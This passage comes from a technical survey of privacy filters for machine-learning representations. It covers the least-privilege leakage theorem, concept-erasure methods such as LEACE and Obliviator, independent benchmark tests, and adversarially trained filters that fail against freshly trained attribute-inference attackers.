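Accuracy fell as the gap closed, as expected, but the theorem can't have forced the drop. It sets a minimum for total error, not for the increase in error, and the classifier without an adversary already made 27.5 points of error, well above the floor of 19.7. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 also added 6.5 points of error and closed the gap by only 0.4, so much of the loss at the strongest setting probably came from the training method. The last column describes the server's own predictions, and an attacker who trains a new classifier on the hidden layer may find a larger gap.

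### Hiding everything except the task

Some designers of split inference have promised representations that contain only the information needed for the task. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, a 1975 computer security rule that each program should run with only the permissions required for its job. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) first formally defined this promise and proved that a filter can fulfill little of it.

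They first define the fundamental leakage, the accuracy of the best guess of S from Y alone, which the user cannot avoid. In the example with rates of 20% and 50%, this accuracy is 65% if the groups are the same size. In LFWA+, a set of face photographs with yes-or-no labels, "Attractive" and "Male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a service that only rates attractiveness also learns something about gender.

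A filter satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

P(best guess of S from Z and Y is right) / P(best guess of S from Y alone is right) ≤ 2^γ.

At γ = 0, Z adds nothing to what Y reveals. "Every attribute" covers anything that depends on the person's record and label, even if the dependence is partly random. For example, someone's location history may make a political affiliation more likely without determining it. The logarithm of the largest such ratio is called the maximal leakage. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) designed this measure in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* for cases where nobody knows which secret the attacker wants.

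Stadler and colleagues measure usefulness on the same scale. The utility of Z is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the task classifier's accuracy to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Their main result, Theorem 2, assumes that every label has a positive probability for every input. Under this assumption, a filter that satisfies the principle with parameter γ cannot have a utility above γ. The result also holds when utility is measured by mutual information. The assumption is plausible when labels are noisy or a matter of opinion. For almost any photograph of a smile, for example, some annotator could label it as not smiling.

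If a task has two equally common labels and the server predicts them with 90% accuracy, the utility is log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = log₂ 1.8 = 0.848 bits, so γ must be at least 0.848. This means that for some attribute, seeing Z as well as Y multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at least 1.8. With ten equally common labels and the same accuracy, the minimum factor is 9. With two labels, one of which covers 80% of people, it is only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125.

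The proof has three steps.

1. Find the attribute that gains most from Z when nobody knows Y. Issa and colleagues construct it by cutting every possible record x into pieces of equal probability and asking the attacker to name the piece. Without Z, all pieces are equally poor guesses. With Z = z, the attacker names a piece of the record most likely to produce z. This multiplies the success rate by R, the sum over all z of the largest P(z | x).
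2. Now give Y to both attackers, and cut the pieces afresh for each label. Knowing Y could reduce R only by ruling out some records. Under the assumption no label rules out any record, so the factor is still R.
3. The label Y is also an attribute of the record, so Z cannot improve guesses about Y by a factor of more than R. Hence 2^utility ≤ R ≤ 2^γ.

The theorem is about the best possible attacker, who knows the exact distribution of the filter's outputs, so it already covers an attacker who has the weights.

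### What kind of attribute has to leak

The attribute that leaks can be an odd one. Suppose the filter releases one bit for each of 1,000 equally likely photographs, 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, and the true label matches the bit 90% of the time. This is the same balanced task at 90% accuracy, and R is 2.

The bit itself is the natural attribute to check. An attacker who knows Y guesses the bit correctly 90% of the time, and one who also sees Z is always right, so Z improves the attacker's success by a factor of only 1.11. The factor rises to 2 if the attacker must instead guess a pair assigned to each person, made up of a photograph number and a ticket number. The ticket is drawn at random from 1 to 9 if the label matches the bit, and is 1 otherwise. For someone who knows only Y, all 5,000 possible pairs are equally likely, so a guess at the pair is right 0.02% of the time. Seeing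 Z as well doubles this to 0.04%, an increase that seems unlikely to concern anyone.

The example also shows that the definition differs from the ordinary meaning of "revealing only the answer". The single bit is the server's prediction. Releasing it violates the principle because, under the definition, the user agreed to reveal the true label, which sometimes differs from the prediction. If the user had agreed to reveal the prediction instead, releasing the bit would reveal nothing more.

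Maximal leakage is therefore more informative when it is low. Issa and colleagues prove that if the factor is R, no attribute's success rate can rise by more than 1 − 1/R, which is about one percentage point at R = 1.01. A large R doesn't establish that the leak is harmful. R can even be infinite for continuous data. They show that this happens when a Gaussian input is released with independent Gaussian noise, however strong the noise. They also describe releases that depend on the record but don't help an attacker guess any fixed function of it, only partly random attributes like the tickets.

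Stadler and colleagues also compare their principle with local differential privacy, in which the phone adds enough noise that the probabilities of any given output for any two records are within a factor of 2^ε of each other. They prove that such a filter satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε, and conclude that least-privilege learning can't be an alternative that sacrifices less utility. That conclusion is too strong, because the same ceiling on utility applies to both, but a filter with local differential privacy may fall well below it. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the bit without noise has γ = 1 and allows 90% accuracy. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 lets the phone report the bit truthfully at most two-thirds of the time, which reduces the server's accuracy to 63.3%. In return for the lost accuracy, local differential privacy protects every individual output,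 whereas least privilege limits only an average.

Protecting only one attribute loses even less task accuracy, at least in practice. When Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on Adult and UTKFace, the two based on differential privacy could lose far more task accuracy than the filters that targeted a named attribute.

### Do ordinary attributes leak?

The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, so it takes experiments to show whether the leak should worry people. Stadler and colleagues used the 13,143 photographs in LFWA+ and 12 of its labels, mostly subjective ones such as "Smiling" and "Oval Face". With each label in turn as the task, they trained a small convolutional network to predict it and released the network's last layer as Z. The attacker held 20% of the photographs as auxiliary data and could query the filter, but did not have its weights. This attacker trained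 a random forest of 50 decision trees to predict each of the other labels from Z and the task label Y. A second attacker saw only Y and guessed the value that most often occurred with it. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

For every task, at least one attribute had an inference gain larger than the task's utility. A network trained to detect smiles revealed whether a face was white. One trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained to detect heavy makeup revealed pale skin and attractiveness.

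They then trained each network again with gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training, against whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute then leaked less, but another leaked more. Every task still had an attribute whose gain exceeded the utility. The pattern was the same with a larger network (ResNet-18), with earlier layers, and on 5.2 million Texas hospital records. On Adult, with income as the task and a different adversarial method, the gain exceeded the utility for two of the four attributes they tried.

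These results are more worrying than the theorem, because race and gender are attributes that people do want to hide. But comparing the attacker's gain with the task's utility can mislead. The gain can reach a factor of 2 for an attribute that the attacker would otherwise guess with 50% accuracy, while the utility can reach at most 1.25 for a task whose most common label covers 80% of people. The gain may therefore exceed the utility merely because the attribute's values are more evenly balanced. The better evidence of a violation is that Z helped the attacker at all beyond what Y reveals.

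### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not prevent a filter from hiding one named attribute. The filter for the mirrored clouds did that while still revealing where in its cloud each point lay. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can sometimes restrict the leakage of a single attribute. But where their result's assumption holds, we cannot infer that a filter that hides race also hides everything else unrelated to the task.

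The theorem also doesn't apply when the input determines the label. For example, a date of birth determines whether someone is over 18, so the phone can work out the answer and send only that, which satisfies the principle with γ = 0. This exception is of limited use for split inference, because the phone has to do the whole computation and the server has nothing left to predict.

A tiny amount of label noise can turn perfect privacy into a formal violation while barely changing what anyone can infer. If the label in the example with 1,000 photographs differed from the bit once in a million times instead of once in ten, the assumption would hold and the filter would still have R = 2. But the attribute that the attacker becomes twice as likely to guess would need up to 999,999 tickets per photograph, and the attacker's chance of success would rise only from two in a billion to four in a billion.

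The theorem covers more cases than Stadler and colleagues state. It is enough for a single label to be possible for every input, because of a property of maximal leakage that Issa and colleagues prove. The theorem would therefore cover a medical test that can come back negative for any patient, even if some patients could never test positive.

### Replies and later work

Stadler and colleagues suggest seeking a better trade-off by studying data that violates their assumption, or by counting only attributes that an efficient algorithm could identify. The second approach might exclude contrived examples like the tickets, but the filter would then no longer be guaranteed to leak "nothing else".

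Some later designs offer narrower guarantees. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) protects one specified binary attribute and measures the attacker's advantage by the gap between the groups, much as Zhao and colleagues do. It also assumes that the attacker has no access to the filter, which excludes white-box attackers. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) adapts the worst-case measure to a secret that the designer chooses. It attributes the method's effect on utility in one test to the secret being only very loosely correlated with the task, but it doesn't establish how that correlation determines the loss of utility in general.

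Fundamental leakage needs a different remedy because it comes from the answer rather than the representation. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* recommends treating individual predictions as potentially sensitive and returning the least informative answer that serves the purpose, such as a broad decision band instead of exact confidence scores.

Designers can also reduce leakage that exceeds the theoretical minimum. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) compared formats in which a robot can export what it perceives to an outside planner. Some formats supported navigation equally well but exposed very different amounts of spatial information, so a designer could choose one that exposed less without making navigation worse.

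## Concept erasure: guarantees against linear attackers and tests with nonlinear ones

The theorem of Stadler and colleagues does not rule out hiding one named attribute. Concept erasure tries to remove such an attribute from existing embeddings without retraining the network that produced them. A hospital could compute embeddings of its X-rays with a public model, fit an eraser on records whose sensitive attribute it knows, and share only the erased vectors. Here X is the embedding before erasure, and Z is the vector the hospital releases.

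The best-known erasers come with a proof against linear attackers, who guess the sensitive attribute from a weighted sum of Z's coordinates. Newer erasers are designed to stop every attacker, but the evidence for them comes mostly from tests.

### Removing the direction that separates the groups

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an early method that works in rounds. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses it as a baseline.

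1. Train a linear classifier to predict S. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove from every embedding its component along w, so that this classifier gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until a new one does no better than chance.

One round is rarely enough, because w usually doesn't point along the line between the two groups' averages. After the projection, the averages still differ in another direction, and the next classifier uses that difference. Each round also deletes a dimension that the server may have needed.

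LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs a single step and, for an attribute with two values, removes a single direction. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its closed form. For a two-valued attribute it reduces to

Z = X − t·c, with t = cᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

Here μ is the average embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and c is the covariance between X and S, a vector that points from one group's average towards the other's. The number t is the least-squares prediction of S from X, rescaled. LEACE predicts the attribute for each record and moves the record's embedding back along c in proportion to the prediction.

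Suppose a share p of people have S = 1. Their average embedding is μ + c/p and their average t is 1/p, so the subtraction moves their average exactly to μ. It moves the other group's average to μ as well. LEACE doesn't need to repeat because it measures along Σ⁻¹c and subtracts along c, whereas INLP uses the same vector w for both. Among all affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) that make the two averages equal, LEACE changes the embeddings least in squared distance.

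Martinsson and colleagues' two clouds, centred at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), are a best case for LEACE. The vector c points along (1, −1), so LEACE replaces both coordinates of each point with their average. The round clouds differed only in their centres, so they now coincide. Z is therefore independent of S, and every attacker's accuracy drops from 95.5% to 50%.

### Why a linear attacker ends up with a constant guess

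When groups differ in more than their averages, as they usually do, LEACE guarantees only linear guardedness. This means that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of S achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. He and colleagues state that this holds exactly when the two groups have the same average, or equivalently when the covariance between Z and S is zero.

A linear attacker computes a score s = a·Z + b. If both groups have the same average Z, they also have the same average score, s̄. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss used to train most linear classifiers, the average loss over a group's scores is at least as large as the loss at their mean. Replacing every score with s̄ therefore never increases the average loss in either group. Since that replacement gives everyone the same score, a linear attacker can't achieve a lower average loss than the best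 constant guess.

Erasing linear information about a sensitive attribute may give little protection against a nonlinear attacker. Suppose everyone in group 0 has z = 0, while half of group 1 has z = −1 and the other half has z = +1. Both groups average 0, so the covariance between z and group is zero and LEACE leaves the data unchanged. Logistic regression can do no better than give everyone the same probability, but the rule |z| > 1/2 identifies everyone's group correctly.

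Even a linear rule can succeed here. If the groups are equally large, guessing group 1 whenever z > 1/2 is right for all of group 0 and half of group 1, or 75% of people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. Linear guardedness stops attackers who fit a linear model in the usual way, by minimizing a convex loss, but not every attacker who uses a linear rule.

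The guarantee also holds only for the records used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues measured both limits on CelebA, using embeddings from four image models and 85 pairs, each made up of a task label and an attribute to hide. The figures are AUROCs for predicting the hidden attribute after LEACE.

| Attacker | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, trained and tested on the records used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
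| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

An evaluator who ran only the first test would have learned nothing, because LEACE produces that score by construction. The third test is the relevant one for a white-box attacker, who can choose any kind of model.

### Erasing in a kernel space

A natural fix is to apply linear erasure to a longer list of features. In the last example, z² is 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1, so the groups have different averages on the pair (z, z²), and a linear eraser applied to the pair would remove that difference. Kernel methods do this with very long or infinite lists of features. Instead of computing the features explicitly, they use a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two records.

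But the same problem can arise with an eraser that works on (z, z²). Suppose group 0 sits at −1 or +1 with equal chance, while half of group 1 sits at 0, a quarter at −√2 and a quarter at +√2. Then z averages 0 in both groups and z² averages 1 in both, so the eraser has nothing to remove. The attacker computes |z² − 1|, which is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1, and again makes no mistakes. Adding z³ to the list wouldn't help the defender, since it also averages 0 in both groups. Adding z⁴ would help here, but other data could defeat the longer list.

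Akbari and colleagues criticize two earlier methods, Kernelized Concept Erasure and kSAL, for relying on linear erasure in a kernel's feature space. This protects against attackers who are linear in that space, but not against those who look for nonlinear patterns there or use another kernel. The researchers note that it would give full independence if the features were approximately Gaussian, much as LEACE did for the two round clouds.

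### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced, still deletes directions but chooses them by a stricter test. The designer picks how many dimensions r to keep. Training then looks for the r-dimensional projection under which the two groups have the most similar distributions. It measures the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

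MMD² = (average similarity within group 0) + (average similarity within group 1) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups).

If both groups have the same distribution, a record resembles the other group as much as its own, and the total is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls smoothly with distance, the total is zero only if the distributions are the same. In the first example, with points at 0 and ±1 and a kernel width of 1, the three averages are 1, 0.568 and 0.607, so MMD² is about 0.355, whereas LEACE's criterion was zero for the same data.

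Training can only make the estimated MMD small, so small differences in averages may remain. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore also describe a version that runs LEACE first and then LEOPARD on the result. They tested LEOPARD on word embeddings, biographies and tweets, and report better nonlinear erasure than earlier methods on many of these benchmarks. The method assumes that all information about the attribute lies in a subspace that a projection can delete. In the one-dimensional example, a projection must either keep the single coordinate, including the leak, or delete everything.

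Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n records, let K hold the similarity of every pair of representations and L the similarity of every pair of attribute values. The estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where the matrix H subtracts averages. It is large when records with similar representations tend to share the attribute. For suitable kernels, the true value is zero only if Z and S are independent. The difference from the earlier kernel methods is that HSIC applies to the eraser's output, so the networks have to produce a Z in which no smooth function reveals S.

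Each round of Obliviator has two steps.

1. Train a network to lower the HSIC between its output and S, while keeping the output dependent on the original embedding, on the input to this round and, if available, on the task label Y.
2. Find functions of that output that correlate as strongly as possible with the things to preserve and have zero covariance with S. Their values become the input to the next round.

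The second step makes the useful information easier for the next network to find. Akbari and colleagues also tried a single network without the loop, and it never reached full erasure.

They used stronger attackers than is usual in this field, training seven support vector machines (classifiers that can draw curved boundaries) and three neural networks against each eraser and reporting the highest accuracy of the ten. Using both kinds mattered because, against one single-step eraser, the neural networks did no better than chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. The attribute was still there, but the neural networks were hard to train on that data. After the team reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

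The main benchmark was Bias in Bios, a set of online biographies used to predict a person's profession, out of 28, while hiding their gender. Attackers could predict gender from the original embeddings with 99.4% accuracy, compared with a base rate of 53.7%. Obliviator reduced the strongest attacker's accuracy to about the base rate. On this and two Twitter datasets, the best earlier method left attackers' accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above the base rate.

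The loss of task accuracy depended heavily on how the attribute and the task were related. In one test on tweets, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of attacks on race to 55%. When both races had the same mix of happy and sad tweets, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues say the skewed sample biased the estimate of HSIC. Zhao and Gordon's trade-off also predicts a loss on such data.

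None of this proves that a trained Obliviator is safe. The theorem concerns the true value of HSIC, while the program estimates HSIC from a finite sample and approximates the kernel with random features.

### An eraser with a decoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) keeps the HSIC penalty but changes how the eraser preserves useful information. An encoder maps X to Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the true value of S. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weighted HSIC term between Z and S. Since the decoder receives S separately, Z does not need to encode it.

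Their theorem assumes that X is built from S and from some other information U that is independent of S, with no two combinations giving the same X. It is stated for discrete data. If Z is a function of X and independent of S, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z and S are known, and it is zero when X can be perfectly reconstructed from them. Z then carries the most information about X that a deterministic representation independent of S can carry.

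The theorem guarantees usefulness, but it assumes the independence of Z and S that provides the protection. Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover whether training reaches the ideal conditions. The assumption that U is independent of S is unrealistic for biographies, because professions differ in their share of women. When Simai and colleagues gradually made U and S dependent in a simulation, attacks stayed at chance throughout, and Z progressively lost the part of U that was tied to S.

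In their tests on Bias in Bios, new classifiers trained on the erased vectors gave these results, with embeddings from four language models.

| Embeddings | Gender, attack accuracy | Profession, encoder–decoder | Profession, Obliviator at similar leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
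| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The encoder–decoder did not use the profession labels, yet it outperformed even the version of Obliviator that did. The erasure was less complete than the profession scores suggest. The attacker's accuracy was two to four points above the 53.7% base rate on three of the models and about nine points above it on LLaMA.

The decoder could also help an attacker who has side information, because it produces one candidate embedding for each value of S, as the reversible flows of Balunović and colleagues do.

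### Independent tests on tables and chest X-rays

The designers of an eraser usually choose the data they test it on. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested erasers designed by other teams. The study's attackers, called probes, were a logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. The researchers trained the probes on representations of held-out records and reported the most successful one.

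The main experiment on tabular data had 1,800 training runs. It used five datasets, each in four versions with different gaps between the groups' rates of positive labels. The runs also varied in network size and input columns, and used three random starting points and seven strengths of erasure. The eraser was the normalizing-flow filter of Balunović and colleagues. Another 60 runs used chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. The tasks were to diagnose edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart, and the attribute to hide was sex.

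The table gives AUROCs without an eraser and with one at its strongest setting. The team had first removed half of the positive examples from the group with fewer positives.

| Data and task | Hidden attribute | Best probe, before and after | Task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | Sex | 0.93, 0.58 | 0.89, 0.79 |
| Dutch census, occupation | Sex | 0.77, 0.52 | 0.90, 0.71 |
| US communities, violent crime | Racial composition | 0.79, 0.55 | 0.85, 0.67 |
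| Taiwan, credit default | Sex | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.68 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race | 0.68, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.64 |
| X-rays, edema | Sex | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.84, 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | Sex | 0.98, 0.64 | 0.85, 0.84 |

On tabular data, the flows came close to hiding the attribute, but task performance dropped. Much of that loss was unavoidable because the team had deliberately correlated the labels with the attribute. None of the 2,040 evaluations had an error below Zhao and Gordon's theoretical minimum. On X-rays, task performance hardly dropped, but sex remained clearly decodable. Adversarially trained filters did much worse there, leaving sex decodable with an AUROC of about 0.95.

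Parikh and colleagues then tried 51 configurations of many methods on the edema task, including most of the erasers described above. A selection follows.

| Eraser | Sex, best probe AUROC | Edema AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.840 |
| LEACE | 0.962–0.963 | 0.836–0.838 |
| Random features, then LEACE | 0.831–0.905 | 0.818–0.836 |
| LEOPARD | 0.834–0.876 | 0.829–0.834 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.561–0.854 | 0.771–0.838 |
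| HSIC penalty in training | 0.521–0.619 | 0.774–0.818 |
| Obliviator | 0.500–0.514 | 0.749–0.759 |
| Noisy bottleneck with MMD penalty | 0.502–0.536 | 0.804–0.806 |
| Score only, sex-blind channel | 0.510–0.512 | 0.825–0.829 |
| Score only, sex-aware channel | 0.513–0.517 | 0.836–0.837 |

The best probe recovered sex as well after LEACE as before it. With the version of LEACE that uses random features to approximate a kernel, linear probes were near chance but nonlinear ones still recovered sex, as expected from the argument about kernels. Obliviator hid sex from all the probes but lowered task AUROC by eight to nine points.

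Of the last three rows, which appear to offer the best trade-offs, only the sex-blind channel passed when the team released the same X-ray record repeatedly. The noisy bottleneck and the sex-aware channel passed when each record was released once, but failed with repeated releases because an attacker can average out the noise. However, the sex-blind and sex-aware channels release only the diagnostic score, so the server has little left to compute.

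These runs are weaker evidence than the main experiment because they cover one task and one random starting point. Parikh and colleagues say the results don't show general limits of the methods. For LEOPARD and Obliviator, they cite papers about different methods, so it is unclear how closely their versions match the originals. LEACE's failure is easier to trust because He and colleagues found the same pattern on faces.

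Parikh and colleagues mainly argue that successful removal makes a model less fair. When one sex has more positive labels, a useful model that predicts the same share of positives for men and women must have different rates of missed positives or false alarms for the two groups. After removal, the gap in these rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31 on the Dutch census data. It shrank on the X-rays, but the model now overestimated women's risk of edema by about seven percentage points and underestimated men's by about three.

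### Attributes that reappear among people with the same label

All these probes tested for the attribute across the whole population. An attacker who knows the victim's task label can compare the victim only with people who share that label, and may succeed even when an attack on the whole population fails. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. As in the attack on the mirrored clouds, the attacker combines Z with a fact about the victim.

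The attacker has to learn the true label from another source, such as a medical record, because a label predicted from Z adds no information beyond what is in Z.

He and colleagues prove that when Y and S are associated, an eraser can't prevent both kinds of leak without making Z useless for the task. Suppose again that 20% of people with S = 0 and 50% of people with S = 1 have a positive label, and that a score is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. Among people with the same label, nothing about S can be inferred from the score. But the groups' average scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the score isn't linearly guarded. Subtracting 0.3 from the score of everyone with S = 1 would make the averages equal. Positives would then score 1 if S = 0 and 0.7 if S = 1, and negatives would score 0 if S = 0 and −0.3 if S = 1, so each person's S could be inferred from their score.

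Real embeddings have many coordinates and a lot of noise, so the effect is usually less stark, but some shift of this kind is unavoidable. The same conflict applies to perfect erasers. If Z is independent of S but still informative about a label Y that is associated with S, then an attacker who knows Y can learn something about S from Z.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can therefore predict the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

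The team also designed a "task-conditional" variant, TC-LEACE, which removes up to two directions: the difference between patients with and without a tube among those who have a pneumothorax, and the same difference among those who don't. It deliberately leaves the overall averages of the two groups different, since the diagnosis already reveals that much. All figures are AUROCs on new patients.

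| Test | No eraser | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, attacker sees only Z | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, attacker knows the diagnosis, scored among patients who share it | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker who saw only Z did worse than someone who knew just the diagnosis (0.804 against 0.886). The second row shows that the embeddings still leaked information beyond the diagnosis, which an auditor who compared only those two scores would miss. LEACE and TC-LEACE leak about equally among patients with the same diagnosis, and TC-LEACE reduces a linear model's accuracy far less, but the first row alone would make TC-LEACE look leakier.

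Neither eraser stopped the nonlinear attacker, and He and colleagues didn't build a nonlinear eraser aimed at conditional leakage. The hospital result comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. On CelebA, where most pairs were weakly associated, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, but TC-LEACE's advantage on the task was small.

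The flow filters of Parikh and colleagues show the same effect. On the Dutch census, the best probe's score for sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52 in the whole population, but rose from 0.77 to 0.79 among people with the same label. The score also rose on the crime data (0.66 to 0.73) and the credit data (0.62 to 0.69).

An eraser can even make an attack more successful. He and colleagues also tried a published method for medical embeddings that subtracts the overall difference between the groups from each record, much like the subtraction of 0.3 above. With this method, a neural-network attacker who knew the diagnosis had an AUROC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the unfiltered embeddings.

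## Experiments in which the attacker retrains on the filter's output

Concept erasers edit existing embeddings to remove a sensitive attribute. Other filters are trained against a simulated attacker, called the training adversary. A filter can defeat that adversary and still leak the attribute, so the most informative experiments freeze the filter and then train a new attacker on its output.

### Training a filter against a simulated attacker

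Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey introduced this approach in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). In one of their experiments, as Martinsson and colleagues describe it, the filter had to remove text overlaid on an image. This was an easy test because the text was unrelated to the picture underneath, so the filter could remove it without losing useful information.

Jihun Hamm's *Minimax Filter* stated the goal as an optimisation problem. Let u, v and t be the weights of the filter, the attacker and the task classifier. A(u, v) is the attacker's average loss and B(u, t) is the task classifier's. The best filter solves

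minᵤ [ maxᵥ (−A(u, v)) + ρ · minₜ B(u, t) ].

The inner maximization finds the attacker that does best against a given filter. The outer minimization finds the filter that leaves even this attacker with a high loss, and ρ sets the weight of the task. Hamm's program repeats three steps.

1. Keep the filter fixed and train the attacker and the task classifier on its output.
2. Calculate how a small change in the filter's weights would change the two losses.
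3. Move the weights in the direction that raises the attacker's loss and lowers the task classifier's.

The direction in step 2 is correct only if step 1 has found the best attacker. A program can find the best attacker with logistic regression but may not with neural networks, in which case Hamm calls the procedure a heuristic.

Hamm tested the filter on faces, speech and motion data from phones. An attacker using the raw data correctly identified gender in 90% of face photographs, the speaker (out of 43) in 62% of recordings, and the phone user (out of 15) in 70% of motion records. After filtering, the accuracy of all three attacks fell close to chance, with little loss in task accuracy. But every attacker was a logistic regression, so the results, like a linear test of LEACE, provide little evidence about nonlinear attackers. The face test also used only 100 photographs, so a measured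 accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 60%.

Hamm also proved that a filter trained on enough records does almost as well on new people. The theorem covers only attackers from the family used in training, and it needs a lot of data. For linear filters and attackers, and records within distance 1 of the origin, the combined loss on new people is within 4(1 + ρ)/√N of the best possible, where N is the number of training records. With Hamm's ρ of 10 and 1,740 face photographs, this margin is 1.05. An attacker with perfect knowledge has a loss of 0, and one that guesses by coin toss has a loss of 0.69, so a margin this large guarantees nothing about the attacker.

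### Why beating the training adversary proves little

Fully training a neural-network adversary after every small change to the filter would take too long, so many programs update the two together. A common method is gradient reversal. A layer between the two networks passes Z to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the adversary's training signal by a negative number on its way back to the filter. Each step therefore improves the adversary and changes the filter to make the sensitive attribute harder to predict.

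The adversary used in training is one network of limited size, and the filter can defeat it without removing any information. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a filter for face embeddings could crowd all its outputs into a small region, where a classifier would struggle to separate the groups. A later attacker could undo this by rescaling the outputs. Their own filter, TEMPER, rescales the outputs before the adversary receives them, so crowding gives the filter no advantage.

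The adversary also has to keep up with a filter that changes during training. Suppose that each time the adversary caught up, the filter switched between mirroring Martinsson and colleagues' two clouds and leaving them unchanged. The adversary's average accuracy could stay near 50%, but whenever training stopped, an attacker newly trained on the filter's output would be right 95.5% of the time. TEMPER makes this kind of switching harder by storing outputs from earlier training steps and continuing to train the adversary on them, so that it retains what it learned about earlier versions of the filter.

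Finally, designers tend to stop training once the adversary performs at chance. An adversary that assigns everyone the same probability also gives the filter no training signal, because changing Z no longer changes the adversary's loss. The real attacker can then train against a fixed filter for as long as they like.

### What fresh attackers recovered from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how misleading a training adversary's score can be. Their filter was a recurrent neural network that turned a tweet into a vector. The tasks included predicting whether the tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, which the researchers had deleted, and whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the author's race (with African-American or Standard American English as a proxy), gender and age group.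 Each attribute had two equally common values, so the base rate was 50%.

After 50 rounds of training the sentiment filter to hide race, the training adversary was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the filter and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time on the same test tweets. There were about 10,000 of these, so the sampling error is only about half a point. (The paper gives the difference as 5.0 points instead of 7.0, apparently because it measures each accuracy by its distance from 50%.)

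The results were similar for the other tasks, although the training adversary always ended within four points of 50%.

| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh attacker, ordinary training | Fresh attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
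| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information. For race in the sentiment task, it cut the attacker's advantage from 14.5 points to 6, but for gender it cut the advantage only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

Most people who use a filter contributed no data to its training. In the sentiment task, the attacker predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 new tweets, compared with 56.0% on the original test set. New attackers also predicted the attributes from the filter's own training tweets with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so overfitting doesn't explain the leak.

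Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, increasing its weight in training, and using several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the filter could no longer learn the sentiment task. When a single adversary had 5,000 hidden units, the attacker's accuracy on age was 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary at all. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed an attribute completely.

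One possible cause is rare words. Tweets that at least nine out of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers were split. A rare word that strongly identifies one group appears too few times in training for the filter to learn to hide it.

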